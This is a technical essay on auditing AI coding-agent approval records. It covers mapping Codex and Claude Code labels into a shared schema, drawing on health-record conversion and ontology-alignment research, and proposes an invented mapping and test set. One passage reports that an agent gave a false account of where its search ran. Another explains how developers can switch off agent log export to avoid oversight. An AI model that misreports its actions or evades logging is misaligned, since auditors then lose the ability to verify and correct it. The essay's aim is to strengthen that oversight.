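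In March 2026, NHS Digital's *GP2GP* page listed plans under consideration for the year, including monitoring degraded entries to fix common causes. That monitoring could finally produce an error rate. Another plan is for the new practice's system to accept incoming records automatically. This would make records available sooner but remove a point at which staff can notice that they have received the wrong patient's record.

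### Four meanings of an empty field

A doctor who finds the allergy field empty needs to know why. HL7's standards include codes called null flavors that give the reason a value is missing, such as NASK (not asked), ASKU (asked but unknown) and MSK (masked, meaning the sender has the information but is withholding it). "No known allergy" records a finding rather than a missing value, and SNOMED has a code for it. Project Wildfyre's *UK Core Allergy Code*, a draft British specification, allows a single field to hold a substance, "no known allergy", a degraded code or a null flavor.

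An approval field can be empty for the same four reasons.

| State | Allergy | Approval | What an auditor should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The patient has no known allergy | The software checked and found no approval | Report a violation if the policy required approval |
| Not asked | Nobody asked the patient | The software didn't check for an approval | Look in other logs |
| Unknown | The patient didn't know | The software checked but got no answer, perhaps because the approval server was down | Look in that server's log |
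| Withheld | The sender may not share the entry | A privacy filter removed the approval | Ask for access to the source record |

In an approval record, "not asked" could mean that the logging software never checked whether an approval existed, as in the table, or that the agent never asked anyone for permission. A schema should use different labels for the two, because in the second case there may well have been no approval.

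Suppose a company requires approval for every deletion, and its records name no approver for 200 deletions. The software found no approval for 20, didn't check 90 and got no answer for 30, and a privacy filter removed the approver from the other 60. A conversion leaves the field blank for all 200. An auditor who reads a blank as "no approval" will report 200 violations, although the source records establish only 20, while one who reads it as a gap in the logs will miss those 20.

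In medicine, this mistake can mean reading a blank as "no allergies" and prescribing penicillin to a patient whom nobody has asked about allergies. NHS Digital's guidance for GP Connect is meant to prevent this. If a record has no allergy entries and no explicit "no known allergies", the system must return an empty list with the reason "No content recorded" and a note that the information isn't available. Yet the guidance later describes an empty list as asserting that there are no active allergies. This presumably means that the record has no active entries, but a developer could easily conclude that the patient has no active allergies.

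Codes that give the reason a value is missing work only if people and software fill them in accurately. D'Amore and colleagues found that a blank in a C-CDA summary sometimes meant that the product never fills in that field, and nothing in the summary showed this. Products had to give a code for each medication but could enter null values for its dose, timing and route, even when the product held that information. Some samples contained "UNC", which isn't a valid reason code and was probably a mistake for "UNK" (unknown).

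GP2GP can also expose information that was meant to be withheld. A practice can hide an entry from the patient's online view, for example because it mentions another person. NHS England warns that the transfer drops this setting, so the patient may be able to see the entry online after moving to the new practice. A fix is planned for 2026. Converting an approval record could similarly expose an approver's name if the converter copied the name but dropped the restriction on who may see it.

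### Why the best results may not apply to approvals

The results for C-CDA and LOINC suggest that people who share a standard don't always use it in the same way. The near-perfect conversions in New York don't necessarily contradict this, because those researchers shared much more than a vocabulary. OHDSI had made the mapping decisions centrally, so hospitals didn't each choose a SNOMED term for the same billing code. Experts then rewrote each search by hand, and the original codes were still in the database to check the results against. When the researchers used only automatic rules, errors reached about 10% for ADHD and more than 250% for rheumatoid arthritis.

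The search also tolerated some conversion errors because it needed only one matching code anywhere in a patient's history. Someone with type 1 diabetes may have 30 relevant entries over ten years. If one of them becomes the ambiguous term for diabetic coma, the other 29 still put the patient in the right group. Hripcsak and colleagues suggest such repetition as a possible reason for their low error rates. When an agent deletes a folder, there is usually only one approval, so if a conversion merges "person" with "rule" in that record, there may be no other entry that shows which of them approved the deletion.

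A company could still use the New York method on its own logs. It would search the source records for every action a person approved, repeat the search on the converted records, and compare the two lists action by action. Comparing only the totals could hide errors, since a conversion that loses five human approvals and adds five false ones leaves the total unchanged.

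## How ontology alignment finds and checks matches

Comparing converted records with their sources finds errors in a mapping that is already running. Ontology alignment, a branch of computer science, offers ways to choose and test matches between terms before anyone converts a record. An ontology is a formal description of the terms in a field and how they relate. It might state that every coding agent is a program, or that no approval is also a refusal. Logicians call such statements axioms, and a program called a reasoner can work out what follows from them.

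A correspondence is a proposed match between a term in one ontology and a term in another. It includes the relation between the terms and a confidence, usually from 0 to 1. For example, "human approval" in one schema might be matched as equivalent to "manual approval" in another, with a confidence of 0.9. An alignment is a set of correspondences.

### How a matcher works

A matcher is a program that proposes correspondences. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) lists the evidence matchers use: the names of the terms, their places in the hierarchy, the individual items filed under them, and the axioms.

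Most matchers start with names. They split "humanApproval" into two words, ignore capitals and punctuation, and measure how similar the result is to each name in the other ontology. They then compare structure. If two terms called "review" have different parents, such as "approval" in one ontology and "product feedback" in the other, they probably don't match. Background knowledge helps when the names have nothing in common. A matcher needs a medical vocabulary, or a language model, to connect a mouse's forelimb with a human arm.

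These comparisons produce far too many candidates, so the matcher has to filter them. *Open Ontologies* (2026) describes a system that at first proposed 12,557 matches between mouse and human anatomy, of which only 10.2% were correct. Its developers then allowed each term only one match, lowered the scores of pairs with similar names but no structural evidence, and raised the minimum name similarity. These changes removed most of the false matches, but the system then found only 73.3% of the true matches, down from 84.6%.

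Allowing each term only one match makes sense for anatomy, where both ontologies list much the same body parts, but it would be a mistake for many log schemas. If the source has "approved by person" and "approved by rule" and the target has only "approved", the matcher will keep one of the two matches and leave the other value unmapped.

The last step is logical repair. A reasoner checks both ontologies and the proposed matches together for contradictions, and the matcher removes or weakens matches until no contradictions remain.

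### Accuracy on a standard task

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared matchers on shared tasks since 2004. One of its longest-running tasks is to match 2,744 terms for mouse anatomy with 3,304 terms for human anatomy. Experts have compiled 1,516 correct matches as a reference. Precision is the share of a matcher's proposed matches that are in the reference, and recall is the share of reference matches that the matcher found.

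Simple name comparison can find many of these matches, while others need careful analysis and sometimes medical knowledge (OAEI, *Anatomy*, 2026). The table shows some of the results from *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025). The third column leaves out matches between terms with the same name.

| Matcher | Precision | Recall | Recall on different names | Free of contradictions |
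|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcha | 95.1% | 93.1% | 82.0% | no |
| Agent-OM | 95.9% | 88.3% | 69.8% | no |
| LogMapLLM | 96.4% | 84.2% | 58.8% | yes |
| LogMap-Bio | 88.5% | 91.1% | 76.6% | yes |
| LogMap | 91.7% | 84.8% | 60.2% | yes |
| Identical names only | 99.7% | 62.2% | 0% | no |

Matcha, the most accurate system, proposed about 73 wrong matches and missed about 104 correct ones. That is accurate enough for a first draft that an expert will check. An unchecked mapping of approvals would need to be much more accurate, because precision counts every match equally. If a matcher maps 19 of a log schema's 20 values correctly, its precision is 95%, but the one wrong match could affect most of the records.

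Agent-OM and LogMapLLM both use language models. LogMapLLM uses one to judge LogMap's uncertain matches. It made about 48 false proposals, compared with 116 for LogMap, but missed about 10 more correct matches, so on this task the model was much better at rejecting bad matches than at finding new ones. Agent-OM relies on language models throughout. *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) describes one version that uses commercial models and a cheaper one that uses open models. The 2025 runs used GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are far behind the models of late 2026, so a newer model might well do better.

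*AgentMap* (2026) describes a more recent matcher that uses a language model to look for both equivalent and narrower terms. Its best version was 75% to 98% accurate on four tasks in medicine and food, compared with 47% to 90% for LogMap. These figures aren't comparable with OAEI's precision and recall.

Results on public tasks may also overstate language models' accuracy, since the models could have seen the answers in training. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* cites a 2024 study by Macilenti and colleagues, who applied a prompting method that had worked on OAEI's tasks to a larger, unpublished alignment. The method lost most of its accuracy and failed on matches where one term was broader than the other. Macilenti and colleagues attributed the drop to the number of candidates and the presence of such matches, so memorized answers may not have been the cause.

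### Broader and narrower matches

Broader and narrower matches are important for approvals because "approved" in one schema often covers several values in another. In 2025, OAEI added a track for relations other than equivalence. Some of its tasks match product catalogs that companies use. The reference for two of these catalogs, GPC and UNSPSC, contains 19,620 matches. Only 255 are equivalences, and 17,738 are overlaps, in which each term covers something that the other doesn't.

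On the product catalogs, no matcher averaged above 10% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. On five smaller tasks, the best average was 31%. The smallest of these tasks, on literature, has 82 matches, of which 12 are equivalences. All five matchers found 11 correct matches, which is consistent with each finding 11 of the 12 equivalences and none of the broader or narrower matches.

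Pour and colleagues also tried a more lenient measure, which gives partial credit when a system matches overlapping terms but chooses the wrong relation between them. Even on this measure, no system averaged above 13% on the catalogs. A company could reasonably let a matcher suggest which approval values belong together, but a person should decide how they are related.

### Repairing a contradiction

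Suppose schema A has two kinds of approval, "human" and "automated", and an axiom that no approval is both. Schema B has only "approved". A matcher that mostly compares names proposes two equivalences:

- human = approved
- automated = approved

If both are true, every human approval is an automated approval and vice versa. Schema A allows no approval to be both, so a reasoner infers that neither class can have any members. B's "approved" can't have any either, because each member would have to be both human and automated. An alignment that leaves a class with no possible members is incoherent. The combined schemas are still consistent, because all their axioms hold if there are no approvals, but adding a single record of a human approval makes them inconsistent.

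An equivalence is really two statements, so the alignment contains four:

1. Every human approval is approved.
2. Everything approved is a human approval.
3. Every automated approval is approved.
4. Everything approved is an automated approval.

Statements 1 and 4 together leave "human" empty, 2 and 3 leave "automated" empty, and 2 and 4 leave "approved" empty. A repair has to remove at least one statement from each of these pairs. Removing a single statement is not enough, but removing 1 and 2, 2 and 4, or 3 and 4 works. Computer scientists call these smallest sets of removals minimal hitting sets.

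| Statements removed | What remains | What a reader of B would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | human and automated are both narrower than approved | an approved action had some kind of approval |
| 3 and 4 | human = approved | a person approved every approved action |
| 1 and 2 | automated = approved | a program approved every approved action |

All three repairs are the same size and remove the contradiction, but only the first is right. A tool that deletes whole matches in order of confidence would never produce it. If the matcher gave "human = approved" a confidence of 0.9 and "automated = approved" 0.8, the tool would delete the second match. The reasoner would then accept an alignment under which every approval in B came from a person.

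Weakening both matches keeps everything needed to convert A's records to B's. Human and automated approvals both become "approved". The repair also removes any justification for converting "approved" back to "human", because only statement 2 allowed it.

*Consistency Is Not Coherence* (2026), which aligns ontologies for defense data, credits LogMap with making this kind of repair practical in a working matcher. LogMap discards the matches that cause contradictions or lowers their confidence, whereas *Consistency Is Not Coherence* varies the direction of each match. It works towards equivalence where the axioms allow it and attaches a counterexample whenever it rejects a stronger match. This approach seems much better suited to audit records. For "approved = human", the counterexample would be an automated approval, which would show a developer exactly what the stronger match gets wrong.

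### When a false match causes no contradiction

The reasoner found the problem only because schema A had an axiom that human and automated approvals don't overlap. Without that axiom, "human = approved" and "automated = approved" still imply that human and automated approvals are the same, but nothing contradicts this. If A has 30 human approvals and 70 automated ones, a search of the combined data for human approvals returns all 100.

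A second test, conservativity, catches the error. An alignment shouldn't add relations between terms in the same schema. This one implies that every human approval is automated and every automated approval is human, and neither relation is in A. Weakening both matches to "narrower than approved" removes these implications, and the alignment passes.

*A semantic approach to mapping the Provenance Ontology to Basic Formal Ontology* (2024) applies this test to a vocabulary for recording where data came from and who worked on it. For each ontology, the reasoner lists all the "every X is a Y" relations within it, adds the other ontology and the alignment, and lists the original ontology's relations again. The alignment is conservative if neither ontology has gained a relation. The paper limits the test to these relations because no program can decide the full version for every ontology in the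 language the mapping uses.

*Minimizing conservativity violations in ontology alignments* (Solimando, Jimenez-Ruiz and Guerrini, 2017) presents algorithms that find such violations and reduce their number. One method is to assume that terms with no stated relation can't overlap. In the example, the program would temporarily add the missing axiom between "human" and "automated", get the same contradiction as before, and repair it in the same way.

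These violations are common. OAEI's conference task has seven ontologies about organizing conferences, which make 21 pairs. Pour and colleagues counted each matcher's incoherent alignments and conservativity violations across all the pairs.

| Matcher | Precision | Recall | Incoherent alignments | Conservativity violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIN | 62% | 68% | 7 | 111 |
| Agent-OM | 64% | 59% | 8 | 101 |
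| Matcha | 77% | 53% | 9 | 90 |
| LogMap | 76% | 56% | 0 | 21 |
| LSMatch | 83% | 41% | 0 | 2 |

LogMap produced no incoherent alignments but still had 21 conservativity violations, so removing contradictions isn't enough to prevent them. LSMatch had only two violations, but it found the fewest correct matches and didn't try to match properties.

It's hard to tell from these results how many correct matches repair removes, because the matchers differ in too many other ways. LogMap's recall is 12 percentage points below ALIN's, which might be due to repair, but Matcha's recall is lower still even though 9 of its alignments are incoherent. To measure the loss, someone would have to run one matcher with and without repair and count the correct matches lost.

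A violation can also come from a correct match. Schema A might list "manager approval" and "human approval" without stating that managers are human. An alignment that implies they are adds a true relation that A left out. A person should therefore look at each violation before deleting a match.

Both tests can miss swapped labels, as can the test for what survives a mapping. If B also has both kinds of approval and the alignment matches each of A's to the wrong one in B, no class becomes empty and neither schema gains a relation.

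### How much a reviewer helps

OAEI also tests matchers that send doubtful matches to a reviewer. A program simulates the reviewer, answering from the reference but giving wrong answers at a set rate. On the conference task, ALIN submitted 554 possible matches for review with the error rate set to zero.

| Reviewer's error rate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 65% | 69% | 67% |
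| 0% | 90% | 70% | 79% |
| 10% | 74% | 68% | 71% |
| 20% | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| 30% | 54% | 62% | 57% |

A perfect reviewer greatly improved precision, but one who was wrong 20% of the time made the alignment slightly worse than it was with no reviewer. Most of the matches ALIN sent for review were false, so even a reviewer with a low error rate accepted many false ones. At an error rate of 10%, only 56% of the matches the reviewer accepted were correct.

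On this task, LogMap depended less on its reviewer. Its F1 rose from 69% to 72% with a perfect reviewer and fell to 68% with one who was wrong 30% of the time. The simulated mistakes were random, whereas a real reviewer is more likely to be misled by similar names, which also mislead the matcher. For a mapping with only a dozen approval values, having two people check every match independently would take little work.

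### Recording the relation and the reason

Many mapping tables have only two columns, for the source value and the target value. A developer who sees "human" beside "approved" can't tell whether they are equivalent. SKOS, a web standard for vocabularies, and ConceptMap, part of HL7's FHIR standard for exchanging health records, both have labels for how two values are related. The ConceptMap labels below are from FHIR Release 5.

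| Relation | SKOS | ConceptMap |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | exactMatch | equivalent |
| Target is broader | broadMatch | source-is-narrower-than-target |
| Target is narrower | narrowMatch | source-is-broader-than-target |
| Similar enough for some uses | closeMatch | no exact counterpart |
| Related in another way | relatedMatch | related-to |

The labels for direction are easy to confuse. In SKOS, the match from "human" to "approved" is a "broadMatch" because the target is broader. A developer translating it to ConceptMap might pick "source-is-broader-than-target" because it also contains "broad", which would reverse the meaning. Even specialists make such mistakes. Pour and colleagues use the symbol ≤ for "superclass of" in their text and for "subclass" above a table of the same data.

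According to the FHIR specification, a ConceptMap works in one direction only, and the reverse mapping should not be assumed valid. For unmapped values, the map's author can have the converter keep the original code, consult another map or write a fixed code. A fixed code of "unknown" would be safe for approvals, but "human" would create false human approvals whenever a vendor added a new value.

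SKOS has no place to record a match's confidence or origin. Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)*, proposed a format that records both. SSSOM can use relations from SKOS or other vocabularies, and it is usually a plain table with one row for each match. A row for the worked example might contain the following.

| SSSOM field | Value |
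|---|---|
| subject_id | A:human |
| predicate_id | skos:broadMatch |
| object_id | B:approved |
| mapping_justification | semapv:ManualMappingCuration |
| author_id | Lee |
| reviewer_id | Ortiz |
| confidence | 0.98 |
| subject_source_version | 2.1 |
| comment | don't convert "approved" back to "human" |

SSSOM requires the two terms, the relation and the justification for each mapping. The field for the source schema's version is optional, but it would be very useful for agent logs because vendors such as OpenAI have changed what their approval labels mean. An auditor could see which version the mapping's author was using.

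SSSOM's *Slot* page lists nine permitted values for the required justification, including manual curation, name comparison, logical reasoning and chaining of earlier mappings. Another is "UnspecifiedMatching", so a row can meet the requirement without any record of how the match was found.

The comment can contain a doubt that the relation does not show. In SSSOM's sample, "apple" is an exact match for "apple (whole)", with a confidence of 0.95. The comment mentions another target that would also cover sliced apples. If the source term includes slices, the correct relation is narrower. A converter that reads only the relation would treat the two terms as identical.

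Confidence scores can also mislead. On OAEI's task about the circular economy (the reuse and recycling of materials), all of Matcha's matches with the highest confidence were false, so a company that automatically accepted the top-scoring matches and reviewed only the rest would have accepted these false ones. Even so, keeping only matches that scored at least 0.9 cut the number of false matches from 222 to 46 and lost no correct ones.

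*Ontology Mapping and SSSOM Updates at Ontologies4Chem 2026* (Hoyt, 2026) covers SSSOM tools for curating predicted matches, workflows for reviewing them, and conversion to OWL, a language that reasoners can process. A company could therefore keep its approval mapping in an SSSOM table and convert it to OWL to run the logical tests.

### Links that claim identity

A statement that two names refer to the same thing is stronger than any match between general terms. OWL expresses this with "sameAs", which lets a reasoner copy every fact about one name to the other. Halpin, Hayes and colleagues examined a random sample of these links on the web in *When owl:sameAs Isn't the Same* (2010) and found that many joined things that were only similar or closely related.

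They describe several ways in which people misuse the link. Two names may refer to the same thing in different contexts, where different facts apply. One thing may represent the other, as a photograph represents a person. Or the two things may be very similar. In each case the author of the link probably wanted readers to find related information, but a reasoner merges all the facts about both things.

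For approvals, a relation such as "account belongs to" would let an auditor get from a user account to its owner without attributing each decision to that person. It is easy to make the mistake of treating the account and its owner as identical. If a company's data states that the account "ortiz" is the same as the developer Ortiz, a reasoner would treat every approval under the account as Ortiz's own, including those made by standing rules.

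### Why errors grow in a chain

An agent's record may go through several mappings before an auditor reads it. If each of four mappings preserves the kind of approver in 95% of records, and the errors are independent, about 81% of records still show the correct kind of approver at the end (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). Real errors aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

When a term in schema A matches a term in B, which matches a term in C, sometimes nothing useful can be inferred about how the terms in A and C relate, even if both matches are correct. The table shows what follows from combining the matches.

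| A to B | B to C | A to C |
|---|---|---|
| equivalent | equivalent | equivalent |
| B is broader | C is broader | C is broader |
| B is narrower | C is narrower | C is narrower |
| B is broader | C is narrower | unknown |
| B is narrower | C is broader | some overlap, if B's term has any members |

The fourth row is the dangerous one for approvals. A's "approved by rule" and C's "approved by manager" are both narrower than B's "approved". Both matches are correct, but a converter that follows them without checking the relations would turn an approval by a rule into an approval by a manager.

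"Close" matches can drift in a similar way. "Approved" is close to "accepted", and "accepted" is close to "received", but a request that a server received may never have been approved. SKOS therefore allows software to chain exact matches but not close ones. SSSOM has a label for chained mappings, which helps reviewers see that the first and last terms may never have been compared directly.

A chain of mappings can be hard to replace with one direct mapping. Fagin, Kolaitis, Popa and Tan proved in *Composing Schema Mappings* (2005) that the kind of rule that can express each of two mappings can't always express their combined effect. The approval example is too simple to have this problem, but mappings that split records across several tables and create new identifiers can have it.

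### When a mapping can be undone

Database theorists have worked out when converted data can be turned back into the original. In *Inverting Schema Mappings* (2007), Fagin proved that a mapping can have an inverse only if no two different source files allow exactly the same converted files. The approval mapping fails this condition. It consists of two rules:

```
human(x)     → approved(x)
automated(x) → approved(x)
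```

These rules allow exactly the same converted files whether the original file records a human approval of action 17 or an automated one.

Most auditors don't need a mapping to have an inverse, which would have to recover everything in the source record. View determinacy is a narrower test of whether the mapped record is enough to answer one particular question about the source. For example, a mapping that drops the agent's working directory has no inverse, but it may still preserve every fact about the approval.

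Few practical mappings have an inverse, so Fagin and colleagues later defined a weaker one, the quasi-inverse. It only has to recover a source file that is interchangeable with the original as far as the target schema is concerned. For the approval rules, one quasi-inverse is:

```
approved(x) → human(x) or automated(x)
```

This answer correctly keeps both possibilities open. But a rule that turns every "approved" into "human" also meets the definition, because converting its output forward again gives the same list of approved actions.

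A round-trip test that starts from schema B passes, because "approved" becomes "human" and then "approved" again. The error appears when the test starts from schema A, because an automated approval comes back as a human one. The test therefore has to start from the source record and include at least one record of each approver kind.

### What log schemas leave out

All these methods depend on what the schemas specify. Medical ontologies can have thousands of axioms, but log schemas are often just lists of fields with a sentence of explanation for each. If neither schema has an axiom against overlap, a reasoner will find almost any alignment coherent. Conservativity is the more useful test for such schemas because it detects when an alignment makes two source values equivalent, even if nobody has stated that they differ.

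Without axioms or a hierarchy, matchers have to rely mostly on names. Pour and colleagues tested LogMap on records about how genes affect drug responses, which have no names of their own and differ only in the drugs, genes and effects they link to. LogMap found no matches until the researchers added names, and changing the links did not affect the matches it then found. Such a matcher would readily match "approved" in one log to "approved" in another, although one could mean that a person agreed and the other that no rule blocked the action.

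A developer can fix part of this by writing the missing axioms by hand. Approvals would need only a few, such as one stating that no single decision comes from both a person and a standing rule. A language model could draft the axioms from the vendors' documentation for a person to check.

But the documentation may not match what the software does. For example, older versions of Claude Code recorded some technical failures as "user_reject". An alignment based on the name would match that value to "refused by a person" and pass both logical tests. Someone would find the error only by causing such a failure and looking at the record.

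## What the cases share, and a mapping built to avoid their errors

The cases so far come from different fields, but in most of them a fact disappeared or changed, and the new record still looked normal.

| Case | Lost information | Did anyone get a warning? | Who noticed | What fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's automated reviewer | whether this reviewer had approved the action | no | OpenAI's developers | a new label, for new records only |
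| Laminar to MLflow | whether a person or a script judged an output | no | anyone who reads MLflow's table | nothing yet |
| Infineon's gateway | the model's reasoning | no | Ye and Lin, who found an empty trace | a direct connection to OpenAI |
| Joch to OCSF | the kind of event | no | anyone who looks up the class number | each operator can override the number |
| Delegation in Aegis | who asked the agent to act | no | the researchers who assessed it | nothing yet |
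| The VA's unknown queue | the link between an order and a clinic | no, doctors saw a confirmation | patients and a technician | Cerner removed unusable locations and added an alert |
| The VA's drug numbers | which drug a patient took | no | a doctor who saw a false alarm | Oracle corrected the messages, for new prescriptions only |
| GP2GP | the code for an entry | yes | staff at the new practice | staff review each entry |
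| Billing codes in New York | the difference between two diagnoses | no | researchers who still had the original codes | definitions written by hand |
| Ontology alignment | the difference between human and automated approval | yes, if an axiom separates them | a reasoner | weaker matches |

People usually found the error because they could compare the record with something else, such as an x-ray they were waiting for. An auditor with only a converted approval record has nothing to compare it with.

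The fixes for Codex and the drug numbers left the old records unchanged. GP2GP is the best model to copy because it gives each problem to someone who can solve it and, for drug allergies, stops prescribing until the problem is solved.

### How agent records differ from health records

Health vocabularies change too, but the labels in agent logs can change with any software release. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, the page that defines Claude Code's approval labels, lists new features, fixes or changes in behavior for more than 20 versions of the software. It also warns that the format of session transcripts is internal and that any release can break programs that rely on it.

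People also have more reason to tamper with agent records. A doctor who orders an x-ray wants the order to arrive, but a developer who let an agent skip a required review might prefer that no record existed. Before version 2.1.217 of Claude Code, developers could use their own settings to redirect some telemetry away from their company's collector. Anthropic has since prevented this, but developers can still turn off log export unless their company locks that setting too. OpenAI similarly keeps Codex's telemetry settings in a file on the user's machine, where the value "none" means Codex sends nothing.

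An agent's own account can be wrong without anyone tampering with it. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region when its request went to Ashburn. They propose recording tool calls, shell commands and file changes outside the agent, then comparing those logs with the agent's account.

Agent records are in some ways easier to convert than medical records. Codex and Claude Code each have a handful of approval labels, while medical vocabularies have many thousands of codes. A developer can also produce most of the approval labels on a test machine in an afternoon and see what the software records.

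### A small shared record

The mapping below converts approvals from Codex and Claude Code to one shared record. The example is invented and based on a version of Codex that didn't yet have a separate label for its automated reviewer.

```
{
  "action_id": "call-81",
  "action_hash": "7c1e...",
  "decision": "allowed",
  "approver_kind": ["person", "automated reviewer"],
  "approver_id": null,
  "approver_id_reason": "not recorded",
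  "holds_for": "one call",
  "policy_version": null,
  "policy_version_reason": "not recorded",
  "time": "2026-03-02T14:05:09Z",
  "source_value": "approved, user",
  "source_version": "Codex before the 19 March change",
  "source_hash": "e90b...",
  "mapping_row": "codex-approved-user-old, version 3"
}
```

The approver-kind field lists every kind of approver that fits the source record. If the list has one entry, the kind is known. If it has several, the kind is unknown, but an auditor can still answer any question whose answer would be the same for every entry. For example, a list of "standing rule" and "automated reviewer" doesn't show which of the two allowed the action, but it does show that no person did.

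The shared record also needs exact definitions. The kind is "person" if a person answered a prompt about this particular call, and "standing rule" if the call went ahead because of somebody's earlier answer. Without these definitions, one developer could count 40 later calls as human approvals while another counted none.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, recommends agreements of this sort between vendors, which it calls cross-framework semantic contracts, because two records can have the same structure and still mean different things. A contract would fix the meaning of core concepts, including tool invocation, delegation, identity and the order of events, and set rules for new versions. Each vendor could still add its own extensions. The survey's list of core concepts doesn't include approval, which would be a useful addition.

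### The mapping for Codex and Claude Code

The rows below name two invented employees, Lee and Novak, as their authors. Each row records the match type and the reason, a practice from ontology alignment. The match type compares the source label with the shared values for approver kind and duration, taken together. "Broader" means those values cover more than the source label does.

| Source label | Approver kind | Holds for | Match | Reason | Author | Schema version |
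|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex: approved, user | person | one call | equivalent | OpenAI uses "user" for direct approvals by users | Lee | since the 19 March change |
| Codex: approved, user | person or automated reviewer | one call | broader | the reviewer may have had this label | Lee | before the 19 March change |
| Codex: approved, automated_reviewer | automated reviewer | one call | equivalent | OpenAI gives the reviewer its own label | Lee | since the 19 March change |
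| Codex: approved_for_session, user | person or standing rule | session | broader | later calls may repeat the label | Lee | since the 19 March change |
| Codex: approved, config | standing rule | unknown | broader | the label doesn't show how long the rule lasts | Lee | since the 19 March change |
| Claude Code: accept, user_temporary, in an interactive session, for anything except file reads and edits | person | one call | equivalent | only file prompts offer session access under this label | Novak | 2.1.287 |
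| Claude Code: accept, user_temporary, in an interactive session, for file reads and edits | person | one call or session | broader | the label covers both choices | Novak | 2.1.287 |
| Claude Code: accept, user_permanent, in an interactive session | person | until someone deletes the rule | equivalent | later calls have a different label | Novak | 2.1.287 |
| Claude Code: accept, user_permanent, in a non-interactive session | person or standing rule | until someone deletes the rule | broader | later calls repeat the label | Novak | 2.1.287 |
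| Claude Code: accept, config | standing rule or automated reviewer | unknown | broader | the label covers several settings and permission modes | Novak | 2.1.287 |
| Claude Code: accept, hook | person, automated reviewer or standing rule | unknown | broader | a hook can pass the request to any of them | Novak | 2.1.287 |

None of the matches is narrower, because a narrower match would add a claim that the source label doesn't support.

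The first row assumes that Codex doesn't use "approved, user" for later calls under a session approval. Lee should check this by approving a command for a session, running it twice and looking at the second record. The same check would show whether "approved_for_session" can be treated as a direct approval.

The row for Claude Code's "config" allows for an automated reviewer because one permission mode is called "auto". The decision event doesn't show which mode applied or whether a program judged the call.

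Some of Claude Code's rows depend on the type of session. A company can record the session type itself, because Claude Code attaches custom attributes to every event it exports. For example, the script that starts a nightly job could add "session_type=noninteractive". Novak shouldn't reuse these rows for Cowork, because Anthropic doesn't define Cowork's labels.

The mapping labels a decision by Codex's reviewer "automated reviewer" even if the user had asked for the action. According to OpenAI (2026), the reviewer can allow a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorized it, but the user may have given that authorization in general terms, without seeing the command.

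### Rules for the converter

The converter should keep every source record and store its hash in the shared record, so that an auditor can check that the source record is the one the converter used. The researchers in New York could measure their conversion errors only because the original billing codes were still in the database. The company also has to copy the Claude Code session transcripts it needs within 30 days, because by default Claude Code then deletes them from the developer's machine.

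An unspecified approver should never be recorded as a person. Claude Code broke this rule before version 2.1.216, when it recorded some technical failures as refusals by the user. The mapping above lists "person" as a record's only approver kind if the vendor's definition rules out every other kind.

Every empty field needs a stated reason, as GP Connect requires for an empty allergy list. The shared record uses "none found", "not recorded", "no answer" and "withheld" as reasons, and it marks text that the vendor's software truncated as "cut short".

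The VA's unknown queue shows why unmapped values should go to someone responsible for them. Codex could already produce such values. The code change *feat: include available decisions in command approval requests* includes decisions that approve a command and amend the rules for later commands, and decisions that amend the rules for network access. These aren't among the four decisions OpenAI has documented for its telemetry, though Codex might record them under other names. If one appears, the converter should put "unmapped" in the shared record, keep the original label and open a task for Lee. The company could also adopt GP2GP's stronger measure and prevent anyone from finishing an audit report while such tasks are open.

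The mapping needs a new version whenever a vendor adds a new kind of approver. For example, a mapping written for "user" and "config" could not have handled "automated_reviewer", which OpenAI added later. Lee should add a row for the new versions of Codex and keep the old row for the old versions. If the meaning of an old label later becomes clear, the company can convert the old source records again. The VA could have corrected its old drug numbers in a similar way.

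### The "undecidable" verdict

Auditors need a way to report that they can't answer a question. Zhao suggests settling four things before anyone looks at the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A claim such as "a person approved every external email in March" can then receive one of three verdicts.

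- The claim is contradicted if the records establish that one email broke the policy. If the violation consists of a missing approval, the log that should contain the approval must be complete.
- It is supported if there is evidence that the records cover every email, and each one complied.
- Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

A claim is therefore much easier to contradict than to support. One email without an approval contradicts the claim that every email was approved, but a thousand approved emails don't support it if the agent could have sent another that nobody recorded.

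Naming the missing record also makes the verdict useful to the company. "Undecidable" alone sounds like an excuse, but if the verdict is "undecidable without the approval server's log for 6 March", the company knows what to look for and what to keep next time. Zhao would also report the lost log as a separate fault.

### A test on twelve invented records

For each record, the test checks whether a person answered a prompt about this call, whether the approval covered exactly the action that ran, and whether the approval was still in force at the time. The labels come from current versions unless the table gives another. The company has turned on the export of tool details, and all the actions ran.

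| Source label | What happened | Person? | Exact action? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex: approved, user | Ortiz allowed one database migration | yes | yes | yes |
| Codex: approved, automated_reviewer | the reviewer allowed a download | no | yes | yes |
| Codex before 19 March: approved, user | the reviewer allowed a download | undecidable | yes | yes |
| Codex: approved_for_session, user | a command ran under an approval Ortiz gave earlier in the session | undecidable | undecidable | yes |
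| Codex: a decision with no row, user | Ortiz allowed a command and changed the rules for later ones | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Codex: approved, user | Ortiz allowed a production change an hour after losing the authority to do so | yes | yes | **yes (wrong)** |
| Claude Code, interactive: accept, user_temporary | Ortiz allowed one deletion | yes | yes | yes |
| Claude Code, interactive: accept, user_temporary | Ortiz allowed a long email | yes | undecidable | yes |
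| Claude Code, interactive: accept, config | a saved rule allowed a test run | no | undecidable | undecidable |
| Claude Code, non-interactive: accept, user_permanent | a saved rule allowed a step in a nightly job | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Claude Code: accept, hook | a web service forwarded the request to Lee, who approved it | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Claude Code, interactive: accept, user_temporary | a script that Ortiz wrote answered the prompt | **yes (wrong)** | yes | yes |

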